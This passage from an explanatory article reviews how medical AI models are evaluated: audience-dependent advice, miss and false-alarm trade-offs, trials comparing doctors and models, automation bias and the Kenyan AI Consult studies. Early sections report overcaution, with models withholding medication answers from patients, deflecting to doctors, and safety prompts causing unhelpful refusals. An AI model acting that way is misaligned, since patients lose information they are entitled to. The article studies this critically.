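Withholding can be defensible, because a doctor can watch for withdrawal symptoms and slow the schedule down, and the doctor's version of each scenario implies such supervision. But a patient who can't get an appointment may simply stop taking the pills, and a general suggestion to see a doctor does little to prevent that. The doctor's and patient's versions also differ in tone and in what they request, so who is asking doesn't fully explain the difference in responses. The researchers chose scenarios in which caution and helpfulness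 conflict, and they warn that their figures apply only to such cases.

The size of the effect depends on the grader. The average gap between the two versions was 0.38 by one measure but 0.22 with the main LLM grader, whose scores physicians checked. That grader also found no omission harm in 86.6% of the answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had marked as harmful in a more structured evaluation. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses a similar result from an earlier version of the study to argue that automated grading may count withholding information as safe. The revised version weakens that argument, because its main grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The structured evaluation may have been too strict, or agreement among the physicians may have been low.

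*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health questions and collected 35,055 responses. The models advised seeing a professional in 95% of responses to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of responses to clinicians asking about the same cases. For clinicians' questions about medication, the figure was 58%. This change in behaviour was consistent across models, but a referral doesn't always replace an answer, because a response that ends with "talk to your doctor" may also contain everything the patient needs.

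Telling patients to see a doctor is also different from telling them to go today. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, tested this with 80 invented patients, 24 of whom had a red flag, meaning a sign of an urgent problem such as an infected joint or a damaged nerve. In January 2026 they gave each case to GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT with three prompts, one for answering a patient, one for a general physician and one for an orthopaedic surgeon.

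| Prompt | Urgent cases without a timely urgent recommendation |
|---|---|
| Patient | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| General physician | 6 of 24 (25.0%) |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

This order is worrying because patients are the least able to notice the mistake. The patient prompt's request for "clear, patient-friendly language" may partly explain it. Gentle wording can sound reassuring, and the raters counted reassurance likely to delay care as a failure even if the answer mentioned urgency elsewhere. The model answered each prompt only once, so a difference of seven cases is only suggestive.

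Gökmen and colleagues also changed a single detail in 20 pairs of cases that should have altered the advice. In six pairs, the model's advice didn't change in the expected direction. NOHARM's variants instead test whether a model ignores details that don't matter. A benchmark needs both kinds of change, because a model that gave every patient the same advice would look perfectly stable on NOHARM's variants.

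*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, treated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. OpenEvidence, which is for doctors, tended instead to err towards caution. The products differ in much more than their intended users, so this comparison can't show that the audience caused the difference.

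### Caution and completeness

A model can avoid errors of commission by recommending very little, and errors of omission by recommending almost everything. In the December version of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues tried to shift models in both directions with two prompts. They instructed models in one prompt to avoid harm at all costs and limit themselves to five recommendations unless more were necessary, and in the other to maximise benefit while minimising harm. GPT-5, which tended to recommend little, became safer when it recommended more, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, became less safe. An instruction to "be careful" can therefore have opposite effects on the safety of different models.

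The July scoring favours completeness. In the persistent white patch case, Plan A lost a third of a point for the uncertain lung function test. With 12 uncertain tests instead of one, its weighted F1 would fall only from 0.98 to 0.94, although the patient might spend weeks having tests she didn't need. The low penalty makes sense if the aim is to prevent severe harm, but someone choosing a tool for a busy clinic should also look at unweighted precision.

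*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an experiment led by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Brief reminders reduced the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, 19 of which improved. But safety prompts can also make a model avoid questions it should answer, as the checklist did on DoseBench, so studies that count harmful choices should also count unhelpful refusals.

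Reporting missed serious cases separately from false alarms shows the trade-off between them. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) does this for decisions about whether to send a patient for urgent attention. Its score weights a missed serious case seven times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Model or rule | Serious cases missed | False alarms among benign cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
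| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 60.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.0% | 26.1% | 58.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 19.9 |
| Flag every patient as a possible heart attack | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Never flag anyone | 100% | 0% | −301.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 missed about as many serious cases as GPT-5.2 but raised far fewer false alarms, so it is better at distinguishing serious cases from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the fewest false alarms of the four models but missed many more serious cases.

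GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3 are harder to compare because GPT-5.2 misses fewer cases, while Kimi K3 raises fewer false alarms. GPT-5.2 scores higher when a miss counts as much as seven false alarms. Based on the published rates and a small penalty for flagging the wrong danger, Kimi K3 would score higher if a miss counted as much as fewer than about 5.7 false alarms. The ratio of seven comes from research on triage that tolerates roughly 5% missed cases and 35% false alarms, and Cortico Health Technologies describe it as provisional. A lower ratio could be reasonable in a town with one overcrowded emergency department, where each false alarm delays care for someone else.

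## Comparing with doctors and testing in use

Error rates like these are hard to judge without knowing how often doctors make the same errors, so many researchers have given doctors and models the same cases. The models have often scored higher, but how much that means depends on the conditions the doctors worked under and on whether anyone has tested the models with real users and patients.

### What makes a comparison fair

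If researchers give the case of the woman with pneumonia to both a model and a doctor, the doctor should have the same facts as the model, the usual reference works and a realistic amount of time. Looking up how often to give levofloxacin is part of a doctor's job, so a test that forbids it mostly measures memory. Doctors did much better on SDBench once they could use references. The doctor should also work in a specialty that treats such patients, and the graders shouldn't know which answers came from the model.

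The task should be one that doctors normally do. A doctor who writes "levofloxacin 750 mg IV every 48 hours, repeat kidney tests tomorrow" has told a colleague what to do, but a page of prose will score higher on a rubric that rewards explanation. This could have lowered the physicians' scores in HealthBench Professional. In the *Nature* study of AMIE, the doctors had to interview patients by text chat, which *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes as unfamiliar to them.

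Giving both sides the same text can also put doctors at a disadvantage, because at the bedside they would see how hard the woman is breathing. A text-only comparison is a fair test of who gives the better second opinion from a record, but it doesn't settle who would look after the patient better.

### Doctors with and without GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 that randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference works and websites. The six cases came from real patients and had not been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised them. For each case, the doctors listed three diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing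 which group the doctor was in.

Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The study's conditions favoured GPT-4 working alone. The researchers had refined its prompt over several rounds, whereas 14 of the 50 doctors had used a language model at most once before. The scoring also rewarded written-out reasoning, and the doctors spent only about nine minutes on each case. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it, but this estimate was imprecise because there were only six cases, and its interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

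*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) reports a similar trial on decisions with no single right answer, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance on a scan. This time the 92 doctors did better with GPT-4, averaging 43.0%, compared with 35.7% without it. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. These scores look low because the rubrics gave points for every answer an expert panel thought reasonable, so a good plan could earn well under half the points.

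The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The researchers suggest that the conversation may have worked as a "time out" that made doctors consider the patient's circumstances. Another possible explanation for their higher scores is that they wrote more. The rubrics didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so a longer answer could raise a score but not lower it.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a third trial, by McDuff and colleagues (2025), in which 20 internists worked on 302 case conferences with a medical version of Google's PaLM 2.

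| Trial | Measure | Doctors | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Median rubric score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | Mean rubric score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Top-10 accuracy | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In two of the three trials, all but the management trial, doctors with a model scored well below the model alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, suggests that the results of the two trials by Goh and colleagues could differ because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. All three trials used models that are now several generations old.

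### o1 and 76 emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the cases from both of Goh and colleagues' trials to OpenAI's o1-preview. Its median score was 97% on diagnosis and 89% on management, compared with 74% and 34% for the doctors without GPT-4. The lead on diagnosis wasn't statistically significant, because o1-preview answered each of the six cases only once. The lead on management was significant, but the length of o1-preview's answers could account for some of it, since the management rubric didn't penalise wrong answers. Different people also graded the two sets of management answers, because the doctors' scores came from the earlier trial.

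The experiment on emergency patients was a fairer test. The researchers randomly selected 76 patients from a Boston hospital and gave their records to o1, GPT-4o and two senior doctors. According to Fortune (2026), the text was exactly as it appeared in the hospital's system, without the tidying that makes published cases easier. The models and doctors each proposed diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told which came from the models.

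| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

These are the shares of patients for whom the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, when little information was available, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better doctor. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients.

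The blinding mostly worked. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If both figures cover all the lists, that grader was right in about 93% of their guesses (15.2 ÷ 16.4). A few lists were evidently recognisable, but probably too few to explain the gap at triage. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, which adds noise to the scores.

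The bigger limitation is that the comparison group had only two doctors. Another pair might have done better or worse, and the patients' own doctors also saw them in person. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and point out that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than the exact diagnosis. On a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which wasn't significantly more than doctors listed. Brodeur also told reporters that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which a diagnosis score doesn't measure.

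The first version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported "superhuman" abilities in its abstract. The abstract of the version in *Science* says that the model outperformed the physician baselines, which is closer to what the experiments measured.

### Advice that doctors leave out

NOHARM's physician study used a much stronger model. In April 2026 Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalists write management plans for six eConsult cases each. Every doctor did two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied, and the benchmark's usual grader scored all 606 plans. Because each doctor worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between doctors largely cancelled out.

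Doctors wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, and doctors with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. Only 72 of the 101 doctors appear to have sent GPT-5.4 any messages. Those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case, and sending more wasn't associated with a better plan. GPT-5.4 often gave appropriate advice that the doctor left out of the plan.

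If doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's alone. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors and AI make different mistakes, which is probably true. But merging two lists can never lower recall, and NOHARM penalises uncertain additions only lightly, so the scoring favours merged plans. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, and a doctor may tell a patient to come back if the pain gets worse without thinking of that advice as part of a written plan.

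It is still unclear why doctors don't get more out of a good model. They may ask poor questions, stick to their first idea or reject correct advice that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that Goh and colleagues' trial tested none of these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of one possible remedy, a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through the case with the doctor.

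The accuracy of doctors using a model depends heavily on what they do when they disagree with it. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and a model in 90%, with independent errors. Both are right in 63% of cases, only the model in 27%, only the doctor in 7%, and neither in 3%.

| What the doctor does with the model's advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% |
| Accepts half of the good corrections and a fifth of the bad ones | 82% |
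| Accepts everything | 90% |
| Accepts every good correction and no bad ones | 97% |

The doctor in the second row does better with the model than without it, but still worse than the model alone. To do better than the model, a doctor has to recognise which corrections are good, and a doctor who could always do that might not need the model's help.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's error without checking it. In the table, the doctor who accepts every answer from the model does well because the model is more accurate than the doctor. For a type of patient where the model is right only half the time, accepting every answer would lower the doctor's accuracy from 70% to 50%. A high average score makes automation bias more dangerous because it gives doctors a reason to stop checking.

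*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from a model's errors when using the model is voluntary. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished, which about 70% did. One group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group did significantly worse.

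The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It probably overstates how much harm the errors did, though, because the comparison group received correct advice, so some of the gap may come from missing good suggestions rather than accepting bad ones. A third group with no AI would separate the two effects.

Errors can also pass from doctor to model, as in Lopez and colleagues' experiment with misleading differentials. If a doctor starts by giving the model a suspected diagnosis that is mistaken, the model may confidently repeat the mistake.

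### When patients ask

Patients are in a weaker position than doctors because they may not know which facts matter. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, language models working alone were good at naming the conditions in written scenarios, but members of the public who used the models were not.

A user in such a conversation may leave out a key symptom, and may then fail to pick the right condition from the several that the model mentions. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases when it has all the facts, and always wrong when it doesn't. If two thirds of users supply all the facts, and two thirds of those who get the right answer recognise it, only about 42% of users end up with the right condition, which is less than half the model's accuracy when it has all the facts.

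Simulated patients that answer accurately from a case file can't reveal these losses, so a product for the public needs to be tested with members of the public.

Such tests can also show which product designs help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a three-arm trial in Google's health app, from November 2025 to May 2026, for people with an upcoming medical appointment. It compared AI agents designed for visit preparation with an ordinary chatbot given minimal instructions. This comparison can't show whether patients prepare better with AI than without it.

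### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from actual care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Since January 2025, a version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, has used GPT-4o to check the record while the officer fills it in, but the officer still makes every decision. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain that the model returns a colour when the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the drugs. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

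This design addresses a problem in the NOHARM study, where many doctors never asked the model anything. An earlier version of AI Consult required officers to request feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

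Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors reviewed visit notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 48% of visits with the tool and about 55% without it. Officers also seemed to learn from the warnings, because the share of visits that began with a red one fell from 45% to 35%. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

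Because the reviewers saw the notes and not the patients, some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. An officer who asks about allergies but doesn't record having asked looks careless in the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write such things down. Reviews by GPT-4.1 showed larger reductions than the doctors' reviews did, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. This difference is a reason to be cautious about using one language model to grade notes that another has influenced.

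Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the control group's.

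The best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be worthwhile given that the model costs about four cents per patient. But the trial was too small to confirm an effect of that size. Researchers would need about 21,600 patients to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with 80% power, and more after accounting for each officer treating many patients. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

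When experts rated the notes, their odds of judging the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high for the AI group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making, but the prescriptions offer less support for that. Among patients with a fever, 42% got the right antibiotic treatment (including none when none was needed) with AI Consult, compared with 46% without it. With only 315 such patients, the trial could have missed a real improvement, but better notes may again account for part of the higher ratings.

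The officers also didn't make full use of a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all, so they failed to fully follow at least 723 sound alerts. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases.

Clinicians also followed some harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where a language model gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted at least part of it in 59% of those visits, or nearly 5% of all visits. Follow-up found no resulting injuries. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues also found no serious harm from AI Consult, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. It also ran in a private network with regular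 audits, so in clinics with weaker supervision the tool might help more or do more harm.

### From a score to safe use

A benchmark score is evidence that a model is safe to use only if several other things are true. Different kinds of study test each of them.

| What has to be true | Study that can test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The patients resemble those in the benchmark | A test on the clinic's own past cases | Depends on the clinic |
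| The model gets similar information | A test on unedited records, or silent use alongside real care | o1 did well on 76 emergency records |
| Users follow good advice | A randomised experiment with the intended users | Doctors left out much of GPT-5.4's good advice |
| Users catch bad advice | An experiment with deliberate errors | Trained doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice |
| Patients do better | A randomised trial in routine care | No significant difference in Kenya |

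A weakness at one step can cancel out strength at the others. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, doctors working alone would make 100 errors. A model catches 80 of them, and the doctors accept half of its corrections, which prevents 40 errors. The model also gives bad advice on 30 patients whom the doctors would have treated correctly, and the doctors accept half of that too, which adds 15 errors. Overall, the doctors make 25 fewer errors. If one error in ten affects how the patient does, two or three patients in 1,000 benefit. A model that catches 80% of errors can therefore have an effect on patients that is probably too small to detect in a trial of 10,000 people.

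In the same calculation, raising the model's catch rate from 80% to 90% would prevent five more errors. Most benchmarks measure only this rate, but persuading doctors to accept three quarters of the model's good corrections instead of half would prevent 20 more errors.

McKinney and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing what a trial should measure. Deaths matter more than prescriptions, but a change in the death rate is harder to attribute to the model because it can have many other causes. A hospital can reasonably measure both, starting with prescriptions and other decisions soon after introducing a tool, then judging outcomes once it has enough patients. The evidence also needs updating because both Penda studies tested GPT-4o. A newer model might give better advice but produce more alerts, which officers might then ignore.

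### What regulators ask for

US regulation of these tools relies heavily on doctors to check their advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software isn't a medical device if, among other conditions, it is for health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to Lazarus, the Food and Drug Administration gave such tools more leeway in January 2026, as long as doctors can check the AI's reasoning for themselves. The Act's exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

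The condition makes sense for errors that a doctor can see. A cited guideline helps a doctor notice that a dose is wrong for the woman's kidneys. It doesn't help with a scan that the model never mentioned, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Doctors who are able to check the model's advice also may not do so. A developer could provide better evidence by testing whether doctors catch more errors with the explanation than without it.

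Lazarus counts more than a dozen new state laws on AI in health care in 2026, most of which require a person to sign off before an AI-assisted decision reaches a patient. Some states go further in mental health. Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of such limits, reports that Nevada bans AI systems from providing professional mental health care, and that an Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy and bars therapists from using it to make independent therapeutic decisions.

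A sign-off rule makes someone responsible, but its effect on safety depends on how that person works. A doctor with 200 AI-written plans to approve in an afternoon has little more than a minute for each, and may accept nearly all of them. This is likely to happen with prescription renewals, because most requests are routine. If the woman with pneumonia later asked to renew a blood pressure drug, approving it would usually be harmless, unless her kidneys had got worse since the last renewal. A state that let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor would need evidence that the model detects such changes. Courts have yet to settle whether the doctor, the hospital or the company that sold the software is liable when a bad recommendation gets through.
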